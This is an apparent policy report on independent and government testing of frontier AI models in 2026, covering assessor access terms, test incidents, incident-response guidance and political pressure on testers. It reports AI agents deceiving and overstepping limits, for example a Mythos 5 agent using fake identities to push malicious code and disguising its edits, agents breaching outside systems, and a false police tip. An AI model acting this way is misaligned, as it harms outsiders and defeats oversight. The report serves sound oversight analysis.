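These terms are much better than those of the OpenAI pilot, but most of Anthropic's outside evaluators don't get them. The company is setting up three tiers of access. In the lowest, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier, though it is reviewing the August risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, which are among the dangers governments worry about most. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. Only METR is in the top tier so far.

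Anthropic also says evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. Yet it pays Accenture to embed evaluators (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). When it announced the arrangement, Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. It gives them access according to what each evaluation needs, which can include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), a post on the thezvi blog, describe the scope of each:

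- **Apollo Research** will place six people at OpenAI for four months. They will check four claims: that training gave models no incentive to work covertly against their developers, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests missed. It sets its own priorities within that run. The two have also provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitors.
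- **Transluce** will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI applies in the later stages of training.
- **Goodfire** will analyse the inner workings of models during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them.

Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work for OpenAI, and that description seems fair. Better debugging may make the models safer, but if a team writes mainly for the developer's staff, its job isn't to check the developer's claims.

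Apollo's terms on redaction are fairly good. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. The terms on access are more restrictive. UA.News reports that OpenAI can withhold material if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create security risks or harm OpenAI's intellectual property, and that Apollo can speak only to employees OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest names.

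Apollo also can't publish anything it learns in those conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. The confirmation rule protects OpenAI if an employee misremembers something. It works well enough for facts that can be checked in a log, but badly for things nobody wrote down, such as a manager's decision to ignore a warning.

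The rule about who may talk to the assessors is probably a bigger problem. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report, says that if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who knows something embarrassing to the company would therefore have good reason not to contact them.

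Sydney Von Arx, the founder of Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack before the company fired him. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and request official statements about things they learn informally.

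The critics are right that this isn't employee-like access, since employees don't need permission to talk to a colleague. How much the difference matters depends on the claim being checked. Apollo doesn't need to read anyone's messages to test whether a model's reasoning is detectable. But reading what staff wrote to one another when an agent did something odd would help a great deal in checking whether models have attempted subversion in internal use, because the formal monitoring records contain only what the monitors caught or someone chose to log.

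### Do government testers have anything comparable?

Neither UK AISI nor its American counterpart appears to have staff inside a developer on terms like METR's. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* said the 2024 American agreements gave the institute access to major new models before and after release. The May 2026 terms added classified testing and access to versions with reduced safeguards. UK AISI has had non-public tools and details of safeguards, and it tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards off, so OpenAI evidently did not carry out the complete cut-off that the press reported in September. This is generous access to models and filters, but none of the public descriptions mentions a resident team that can read internal documents and question staff.

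The access government testers need depends on what they are testing. They are best at work such as measuring a model's hacking ability or breaking the filter that blocks dangerous biology requests. For this they need a helpful-only model (one not trained to refuse harmful requests), safeguards they can switch off, classifier scores and enough time. To judge whether a developer could lose control of its own agents, they need training records and staff interviews. Private assessors are currently far ahead of government testers in this second kind of testing.

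Private assessors have also begun to match governments at comparing unreleased models across companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four developers provided their most capable internal models, the models' raw chains of thought, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose. The exercise isn't tied to product launches, so it can cover models that a company uses internally and never sells. A government tester who sees a model only shortly before release would miss those models.

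Developers could close part of the gap with little effort by giving the institutes the assessors' full reports, such as the 61 pages from OpenAI's pilot. UK AISI and the US centre already handle confidential material from these companies. Their staff could then check whether the redactions in the public version hid anything important, even without working at the developer's offices.

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in large banks. The comparison overstates METR's independence, because a bank can't choose its inspectors or send them away. Government staff would fit the comparison better, but the American centre is too small to provide them. Placing six people at each of the five developers that have signed agreements with it would take 30 people, roughly its entire estimated staff.

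## Who is responsible when a test harms outsiders?

A tester who receives a model without its filters takes over part of the developer's job of preventing the model from causing harm. Capability tests make that job harder. To measure how well a model can hack, a tester wants it to have no filters, good tools, a realistic network and often an internet connection, because a real attacker would have all of these. If the model then does something the tester didn't intend, no filter blocks it, and it may be able to reach people outside the test.

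Measuring a success rate precisely takes many runs, and each run adds to the risk of harming outsiders. If an agent has a hypothetical 1% chance of doing something harmful outside its task in each run, the chance of at least one accident is about 10% over ten independent runs and about 63% over 100. Good containment removes most of this risk because it keeps the agent from reaching anything outside the test.

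### UK AISI's tests in July 2026

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, UK AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times, using seven models and two simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because people were vigilant.

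AISI had set the test conditions. It allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools, and it switched off the developers' classifiers, which it can do as a trusted testing partner. It didn't tell the agents to leave outsiders alone, because the need to do so had not been clear with earlier models. In some runs, a mistake in the task prompt led the agent to conclude that it could succeed only by going beyond the intended task. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks make this behaviour more likely, but some agents behaved the same way when the instructions were correct.

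Nobody had set up monitoring to watch the runs as they happened. The unsanctioned activity started on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security team noticed through its general monitoring that unusual data was leaving a test machine. Staff stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* says researchers halted the exercise after around an hour, which makes the response sound faster than it was because it had taken three days to notice the activity. At least one member of the public had challenged the code before the institute stopped the attack.

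AISI informed GitHub, which hosted the project, before publishing its report on 4 August. Together they removed what the agent had left behind and notified the users it had interacted with. AISI also contacted other affected parties. AISI mentions no warning from Anthropic or OpenAI in the report, although a developer can in principle stop a classifier from blocking and still use it to raise alerts.

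### Was the model or the test at fault?

Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. The runs were not independent, because one agent had left accounts and instructions in public, and later agents found and reused them. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to a single sustained effort by one agent. A calculation that assumes independent runs puts the chance of a gap this wide between two equally risky models at about 1 in 50, so it overstates the evidence that the two models differ.

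Anthropic accepted that its model had behaved badly, and in its own assessment called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". It is less clear whether the model knew it was dealing with real people. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the model judged that GitHub was probably real, but the model still seems to have concluded that the developers it was targeting were part of the test.

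In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations at UK AISI. Mythos 5 again frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

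Telling the model in its prompt to leave real people alone might not have been enough, because a model that convinces itself everyone is simulated can follow that instruction and still attack real people. In a post about the investigation, AISI (2026) said test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. That is the right rule for a tester, and it makes the institute responsible for the open connection even though Anthropic trained the model. But it doesn't excuse Anthropic, because its customers also give its models internet access, usually with much less protection than a government laboratory has.

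AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. It resumed most testing about nine weeks later, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By then, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, it had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run, and reconsidered how it designs them. Staff now have to justify internet access for each test, and AISI promised extra checks that an agent can solve the task by the intended route. By the time iTnews reported on the incident, AISI had also scanned around 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour it might have missed.

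AISI says it already had fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. It therefore knew how to add them, but had left them out of a test of the models most capable of hacking. The institute says it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough.

### Accidents at the companies

Developers made similar mistakes with their own tests. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its hacking evaluations. It found three cases of Claude models gaining unauthorised access to outside organisations' production systems, according to The Space Lab's *Trump’s White House Is Testing OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google* (2026). TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that Anthropic mainly blamed its test software and operational failures. A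 misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the test machines connected to the internet, although the models' instructions described an offline simulation.

Anthropic and its partner made a different mistake from UK AISI's. They were wrong about whether the test machines were online, while UK AISI knew its agents were online but misjudged what they would do there. Trying to load an outside web page from the test machine before the first run would have caught Anthropic and its partner's mistake. When a contractor is involved, each side may assume that the other has done this check.

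Anthropic had three successful break-ins in 141,000 runs, or about one in 47,000, while UK AISI had unsanctioned actions in about one run in 12. These rates don't show that Anthropic's tests were safer, because Anthropic's counts only successful break-ins and UK AISI's includes failed attempts. Most of Anthropic's runs also presumably had no live connection, so an agent that tried the same thing would have failed.

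Axios reported that another independent tester disclosed incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on the same day as UK AISI. An opinion piece in TechRadar counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions during training or testing, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. About half reached an outside party. The writer co-founded the security company Mitiga and has a commercial interest in the subject, and his own tally of more than 80 is hard to check. Meta's disclosures included incidents with its coding model, according to Eastern Eye. Google's included a breach by a Gemini model in May.

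The companies were often much slower than UK AISI to find an incident or tell anyone about it. The company figures here come from TechRadar:

| Incident | Delay |
|---|---|
| UK AISI, actions against outsiders, from 25 July | 3 days until the institute noticed; GitHub heard within a week after that |
| Anthropic, a made-up tip sent to Philadelphia police by a model, 18 July | 72 days until anyone detected it |
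| OpenAI, breach of Australia's Medicare portal, June | 84 days until OpenAI told the government |
| Google, breach by Gemini, May | About four months until Google confirmed it |

The delays measure different things, and companies have far more runs to search than a small institute. Even so, a false report to the police can hurt someone within hours.

### Ten practices, and who can carry them out

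On 16 October 2026, CAISSI, the National Security Agency and CISA published ten practices for handling such accidents. The practices are voluntary and draw partly on CAISSI's experience of testing frontier models securely, according to Executive Gov. The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. The AI system is therefore the source of the incident, rather than its target as a computer system would be in an ordinary cybersecurity incident. The definition also covers incidents that don't involve hacking, such as unauthorised payments or messages to outsiders.

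The practices are for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, so they apply to both the developer and the government institute testing its model. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises what each practice involves. The last column divides the duties according to what each side controls when a government tester runs a closed model in its own test environment. This division is not the agencies' own.

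| Practice | Main steps | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical controls | Limit access to what the task needs, allow connections only to approved addresses, and build a quick way to stop the agent | Tester for the network and tools; developer for access to the model |
| 2. Readiness | Hold drills and assess the risks; start only if senior leaders accept them | Both |
| 3. Monitoring | Define what the agent may do, and watch the model, its software, the machine and the network | Tester for the machine and network; developer for the model's internal signals |
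| 4. Testing the monitors | Attack the monitors on purpose, and keep agents away from the logs | Each for its own monitors |
| 5. Evidence | Preserve the model's weights, the test environment and tamper-resistant logs | Developer for the weights; tester for the environment and logs |
| 6. Shutdown | Stop the agent, pause similar ones and cancel any credentials it obtained | Tester for its own runs; developer for the same model elsewhere |
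| 7. Restart | Rebuild from clean copies, and confirm that the new controls would have caught the incident | Tester, with the developer's help if the model or its safeguards change |
| 8. Affected parties | Notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised, and share timelines and transcripts | Tester first, using the developer's records where needed |
| 9. Government | Make any reports the law requires, and volunteer details of incidents and near-misses | Both |
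| 10. The public | Publish details where appropriate, as early as feasible | Both |

The tester should have the first duty to notify the victims, because it knows what the test was for and which machines it used. A developer may see that its model contacted an unfamiliar server but not know whether that server was part of the test. If the tester hasn't told the victims by a set deadline of, say, three days, the developer should do so, because the victims need the warning regardless of who sends it.

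UK AISI's July test fell well short of these practices on network limits and monitoring, but did much better on shutdown, notification and publication. The practices didn't exist at the time, and as American guidance they don't bind a British institute. UK AISI said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was contributing expertise to shared standards and did not seek to mandate requirements for developers.

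The Australian government also issued guidance, on 12 November 2026, after the breaches of its systems. *Securing AI testing environments* covers tests with reduced or disabled safeguards and is mainly for the senior leaders who authorise them. It recommends practising emergency shutdowns and using credentials that expire quickly and can be revoked by operators. It also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, which is the mistake UK AISI made in July.

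### What nobody has clearly agreed to do

The American definition is hard to apply in some cases. An action counts as "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor an adversarial source directed it, so the agencies exclude actions caused by a prompt injection, which TechRadar calls a blind spot. In UK AISI's tests, one agent left instructions that other agents found and used. If the first agent counts as an adversarial source, the later agents' actions might fall outside the definition, even though the institute started all of the agents and no human attacker was involved. The faulty prompt raises a similar problem. If an agent goes beyond its task because its instructions seem to leave no other way to succeed, it has done something nobody wanted, but its operator helped cause it.

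A second gap concerns how the developer's and tester's settings combine. A developer may agree to switch off its classifiers because it assumes the tester's network is closed. The tester may open the network because it assumes the model's training will keep it away from outsiders. Each decision can look reasonable, but together they produced the conditions of July. Someone has to approve the whole set-up. The practice on senior leaders comes closest to requiring this, but a joint test has two sets of leaders. Both could sign one page that lists the model version, the disabled safeguards, every route to the outside and the people who will monitor the test.

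Monitoring by the developer would provide a useful second check, but it would also reveal the government's secret test questions to the developer. For ordinary hacking tests, the tester could accept this and write new tasks later. For classified work it can't, so the tester would need to run the developer's monitoring software on its own machines and let only its own cleared staff see the alerts.

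It is also unclear who should pay if a test causes damage. A victim could blame the tester for opening the network, the developer for training the model or a contractor for connecting the wrong machine. Legal 500's *Responding To AI-Driven Cyber Incidents* (2026) says rogue AI incidents raise novel legal questions. National Law Review advises companies to check what their contracts with model developers say about notice, cooperation, confidentiality and indemnity, meaning who covers whose losses. That advice also applies to testing agreements. A government and a large developer can settle who pays later, but a volunteer who maintains free software can't easily afford to sue either of them.

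NIST has acknowledged part of this problem. More than 400 people attended its workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, and ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants wanted stronger contract terms on notifying others and on vendors' responsibilities. NIST plans to update its main guidance on incident response. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions that may cause harm. Until contracts or guidance settle this, the safest rule is that whoever starts a run is responsible for containing it and telling anyone it harms, whatever the developer may owe the tester afterwards.

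### What safer tests cost

A closed network makes a test less realistic. A real attacker can look up documentation and download tools during an attack, and an agent that can't may fail at something it could do in the real world. Testers can avoid much of this problem by putting copies of common tools and documents inside the test network. They can't copy the whole internet, so a failed run may still understate the model's ability. A success is as informative as it would be on an open network, and UK AISI's strongest hacking results, on Zero Energy, came from a test without internet access.

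Simulated people are a harder problem because, if a model attacks someone it takes to be fictional, the developer can reply that it would have spared a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues give a good reason not to accept that reply too quickly, since Mythos 5 gave the same kind of justification when its targets were real. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence of an alignment failure, even if the model's reasoning mentions that the setting may be simulated. Simulations like those AISI used on GPT-6 Astra in September can't reliably show how often a model would deceive real people, but testing it on unsuspecting strangers is not an acceptable way to find out. Testers could instead recruit software maintainers who agree to review code in a closed copy of their usual site, without knowing which contributions come from an agent.

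Monitoring takes money and staff time. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring system adds an estimated 20% to the computing used by the activity it monitors. OpenAI also said its stricter environments had required substantial engineering work and delayed its research. If a test costs $1,000 in computing, monitoring would add $200, a small price for avoiding an attack on an outsider. The engineers' time is probably the greater burden for a government institute with a small staff.

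Even a good monitor may be too slow to prevent harm. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If the alert is about a likely violation of a critical security boundary, its teams then have 30 minutes to show that the alert is a false alarm, and must pause the activity if they can't. That would have been much faster than the three days in July, but an agent can send a threatening message in seconds. The network therefore has to block irreversible actions before they reach anything outside the test. Monitoring can then look for agents trying to get around the block.

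## Can government testers stay independent of companies and politicians?

UK AISI published an account of its July accident a week after stopping the tests, although the account reflected badly on both the institute and Anthropic. A government tester is independent if it can report an unwelcome result without losing something it needs for the next test. Companies can prevent this by refusing access to their models or withholding consent to publish. A tester may also go easy on a safeguard it helped repair, and ministers or White House officials may suppress a finding or replace the people responsible for it.

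### Pressure from companies

Neither the British nor the American testers can make a developer hand over a model. In September 2026 the press reported that UK AISI had been cut off from OpenAI's and Anthropic's new models. The institute has since tested GPT-6.2 Astra, so any cut-off was brief or partial, but the institute could have done little about a longer one.

Testers can feel pressure without anyone threatening them. UK AISI broke GPT-5.6's safeguards in every round of testing, and the safeguards section of the system card for OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, mentions no jailbreak testing by the institute. There may be an innocent reason, such as a lack of time before the launch. But testers who will need access to a company's future models have a reason to be tactful about its current one, and outsiders can't tell whether they have held back criticism.

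A company can give testers access to its model and still keep the results private. The first American testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, did not provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Much of what the public knows about government testing therefore comes from system cards, which the developers write. Transformer noted in July that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found but none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found none, may not have looked for them, or may have found some that the companies left out.

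Selective publication can mislead even if every published result is accurate. Suppose testers complete 40 evaluations, of which 10 go badly for the developer. If companies agree to publish 90% of the good results and 40% of the bad ones, the public sees 27 good results and 4 bad ones. About 13% of the published results are bad, compared with 25% of all results.

UK AISI has published some results from its own tests that are awkward for developers. In September, less than four weeks after OpenAI published more flattering figures, the institute reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. This is good evidence that companies don't control everything the institute publishes, though readers can't tell from it what the institute left out.

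A subtler risk is that testers will judge their own advice. OpenAI changed its safeguards in 2025 in response to UK AISI's reports. When the same people test the next version, they are partly checking whether their own work helped. They may also look for flaws where they found them before and miss new ones elsewhere.

The team that broke the last version is well placed to check the repair. A rule as strict as the one for financial auditors, who generally may not audit accounts they helped prepare, would waste that team's knowledge. UK AISI has also shown little sign of leniency, given how often it broke GPT-5.6's safeguards. A reasonable precaution would be to have a second team that had no part in the repairs, perhaps borrowed from another country's institute, test the same version for the same number of hours. If the second team found serious flaws that the first had missed, UK AISI would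 know that the first team's familiarity with the safeguards had become a weakness.

### What goodwill has achieved

Supporters of the voluntary arrangement can point out that, without any law requiring it, companies have given testers access to unreleased models and live classifier scores and have made quick repairs, such as OpenAI's one-day fix to ChatGPT Agent.

A company can comply with a legal order to allow testing while giving the testers little help. Engineers who want the tester to succeed will also explain where they think the filter is weak, which may save weeks of searching. Transformer writes that UK AISI routinely finds vulnerabilities that other government agencies overlook. The institute also has influence inside the British government, where its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is the prime minister's AI adviser. This helps the institute's findings get the prime minister's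 attention, but it also means that one of its leaders advises a politician who may find a result inconvenient.

Most of the published successes involve flaws that a company could fix without serious harm to its business. These successes are weak evidence of what would happen if a tester's result threatened a major launch, when the company's interests and the tester's would conflict most.

In June 2026 OpenAI lobbied for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities, and its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, praised the sophistication of the centre's testing. One cynical explanation is that companies like a tester that can't compel them to do anything. OpenAI may also have preferred experienced civilian testers to the security officials who were taking over by then, because those officials might delay its products.

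### How the American centre lost its public role

In April 2026 the White House forced out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became CAISI's director. Some officials blamed the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report from June. CAISI's May announcement about Google, Microsoft and xAI disappeared because White House officials told the centre to remove it while they finished an executive order on AI security, according to the same report.

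The president signed that order on 2 June. The following week, people familiar with the matter told the Journal that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials had instructed CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies put the order into effect.

Cairncross and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted security to play a larger part in testing, and some officials saw the halt as a bid to control it, so the motive doesn't seem to have been to spare companies embarrassment. The more industry-friendly advisers, such as the investor David Sacks, were warning that overzealous testing by anyone could slow deployment. A tester can therefore lose its independence to politicians who are stricter with companies than it is.

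Politics had already affected what NIST published. In October 2024, researchers at a conference in Virginia spent two days attacking several AI systems and found 139 new ways to make them misbehave. NIST finished a report on the exercise near the end of the Biden administration. According to MPost's *NIST's Unpublished AI Risk Study Remains Shelved Amid Administrative Change* (2025), the report was one of several NIST documents on AI that stayed unpublished because they might conflict with the new administration's policies.

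Politicians can also promote a report they like. In 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that "American AI dominates". CAISI, however, warned that its measurements had known limitations and did not prove any model superior in general, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*. The comparison also left out xAI's Grok. The figures may well be right, but an administration can still give the public a distorted picture by publishing tests of foreign models and holding back tests of American ones.

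In August, Congress began asking why CAISI's reports had stopped, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). By 8 November, when the article appeared, Burns's replacement had also resigned and the head of NIST was the centre's acting director. Two anonymous former officials told the AP that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

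Critics fear that the White House could now alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. The Associated Press gives no example of an altered finding, and the White House did not answer its specific questions about the centre. But an informal reporting line makes such changes harder to trace than a formal one, because an official who asks for a change in conversation may leave no record for Congress or a court to examine.

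### What exactly stopped

The June instruction covered only model assessments, which report how particular AI systems did in the centre's tests. The centre kept testing models internally and working with other agencies, and documents issued since then show that it also kept publishing other kinds of work. The Associated Press article's statement that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" is therefore too broad if taken literally.

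| Date in 2026 | Publication | Who issued it | Results for a named model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability | NIST, from joint tests with UK AISI | Yes |
| 16 October | Ten practices for handling incidents | CAISSI, the National Security Agency and CISA | No |
| 28 October | DualChem, the chemistry benchmark | Scale | Scale tested about 30 models |
| 2 November | Report on the May workshop about AI incidents | NIST | No |
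| 24 November | Draft guidance on measuring uplift | CAISSI | No |

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, NSA and CISA, lists ten practices that draw partly on the centre's own tests, Executive Gov reported, so the public still gets some lessons from the tests without the scores. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a summary of participants' views from the May workshop. The NIST draft on uplift came out 16 days after the Associated Press article and explains how to run a test, so it doesn't contradict the claim about model reports either.

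DualChem is a harder case because the centre helped develop it. But a private company announced the benchmark, ran the models and released the results. FedScoop reported an average and a top score without linking scores to particular models.

The Kimi K3 assessment is a true exception to the halt, because it includes results from July and so must have been published after the June instruction. It covered a Chinese open-weight model, so no American company's secrets were at stake, and the administration's AI Action Plan directs the centre to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models. The halt therefore seems to have mainly affected assessments of American models.

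Officials had indicated that the halt would last while agencies implemented the executive order. The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the order's testing framework, but three months later the Associated Press still described the reports as stopped. The guidance can help a company design its own tests, but a hospital choosing between two models needs the test results.

### Executive Order 14409

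The order that prompted the halt, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the National Security Agency (NSA) a central role in testing. The NSA is the American counterpart of Britain's GCHQ, and it both breaks into foreign networks and helps protect American ones. The order's section on frontier models works as follows:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, consulting NIST and others, develop classified benchmarks for AI models' hacking abilities.
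2. The NSA's director, after consulting several White House and security officials, determines when a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners.

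The partners are organisations, such as operators of critical infrastructure, that get a model early so that they can strengthen their defences. The order says nothing in the section authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models. It covers only hacking, so a model that is poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would fall outside it.

According to Stanciuc, a White House official said the administration had met the 60-day deadline for the framework. But outsiders cannot judge the result. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the administration had not disclosed the document, the measures it would use or when companies would start using it.

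The 30 days were a compromise. A draft in May allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. Thirty days is plenty of time to run existing benchmarks or look for a jailbreak, but too short to build a new test network like UK AISI's, which took five months, or to run a long uplift study. Because the period is "up to" 30 days, a developer could also offer much less. The period ends when the model is released to trusted partners, though, so testers may get more time if the public release comes later and the developer leaves their access open.

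The Congressional Research Service warns that the framework will have gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short. It also points out that collecting sensitive details of many models in government systems would create a target for attackers.

Developers may find it hard to decline. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as voluntary in form but building significant institutions. The government can also act without a company's consent. By July it had imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which interrupted access to them, and had delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it.

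CAISI had only a marginal role in those decisions. It appears to have tested the Anthropic model days before the model went offline, and the centre's head at the time, Chris Fall, received a briefing on the model's capabilities. But Transformer concludes that the evaluations had little influence, and attributes the outcome to a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. If that is right, companies may learn that lobbying the president's staff helps them more than doing well in a test.

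The centre still has some role in the new process. The signed order added the commerce secretary, acting through NIST, to the officials who must be consulted on the framework as a whole. But it doesn't name NIST among those the NSA's director must consult about the threshold. The Journal reported that a national-security memorandum from the same week also left CAISI out of its section on AI threats.

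### Who checks the NSA?

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, leaving nobody outside with the right expertise to catch a mistake. The order's wording is slightly ambiguous, because the "determination" it gives to the director could mean only setting the threshold. In that case, the order doesn't specify who applies the threshold to a particular model, though the NSA probably would, since it runs the benchmarks.

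The NSA also has its own interest in using advanced models. According to the Congressional Research Service, the June memorandum that left CAISI out of its section on AI threats also tells national-security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. An agency that wants to use a model in its own operations has a reason not to disclose an ability that the model's other customers would want to know about.

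Liu proposes that the Department of Defense bring in outside assessors from federally funded research and development centres. These are non-profit organisations such as MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which work for the government under long-term contracts. They already have secure buildings and staff who know AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government officials would still make the final decision. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, because early access to the best models is valuable and companies can't currently tell how to qualify.

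A second assessor helps more if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose the NSA's benchmark misses one dangerous model in ten and the assessor's own test misses one in five. If the errors are independent, both tests miss only one dangerous model in 50. An assessor that only reviews the NSA's tasks will probably miss many of the same models. The proposal would also do little to make testing independent of politicians. The research centres would be independent of the AI companies, but the government funds them, and several work for the department that contains the NSA.

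There are good reasons to keep much of this secret. A hacking benchmark may use flaws that nobody has fixed, and publishing them would help criminals. A developer that knew the exact tasks and threshold could tune a model to score just below that threshold. Announcing that an unreleased model can break into well-defended systems would also show foreign spies which weights to steal.

These reasons apply mainly to the tasks and to results for models still in development. They don't justify withholding the number of models the NSA has assessed, the names of the companies taking part, or a summary of the results once a model is on sale. UK AISI works closely with Britain's intelligence services, yet it published the success rates of two OpenAI models on its hardest hacking test without giving attackers usable instructions. Classified hacking scores also don't help people who are worried about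 other risks. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a security matter overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

### Compulsory tests and audits

The European Union has used legislation to deal with the problem of access. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model through an interface, or even to the source code. It can use these powers to check compliance when a company's documents are not enough, or to investigate serious risks across the EU. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

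The threat of a fine makes refusal expensive, but it may also make developers less candid with the Commission. Engineers told UK AISI about known weaknesses because they wanted help fixing them. If the same admissions could become evidence against their employer, a lawyer would probably ask them to answer only the questions they were asked. The formal steps could also take longer than a developer needs to release its next model. The Commission is a political body too, and it has to weigh its trade relations with a US government openly hostile to foreign regulation of American AI.

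Giving the two jobs to separate bodies could preserve some of the candour. A technical institute could help developers fix flaws before release, while a regulator with legal powers tested whether the finished product complied with the law. The institute would have to tell the regulator about serious flaws that the developer refused to fix. Otherwise, a company could use its friendly relationship with the institute to hide them.

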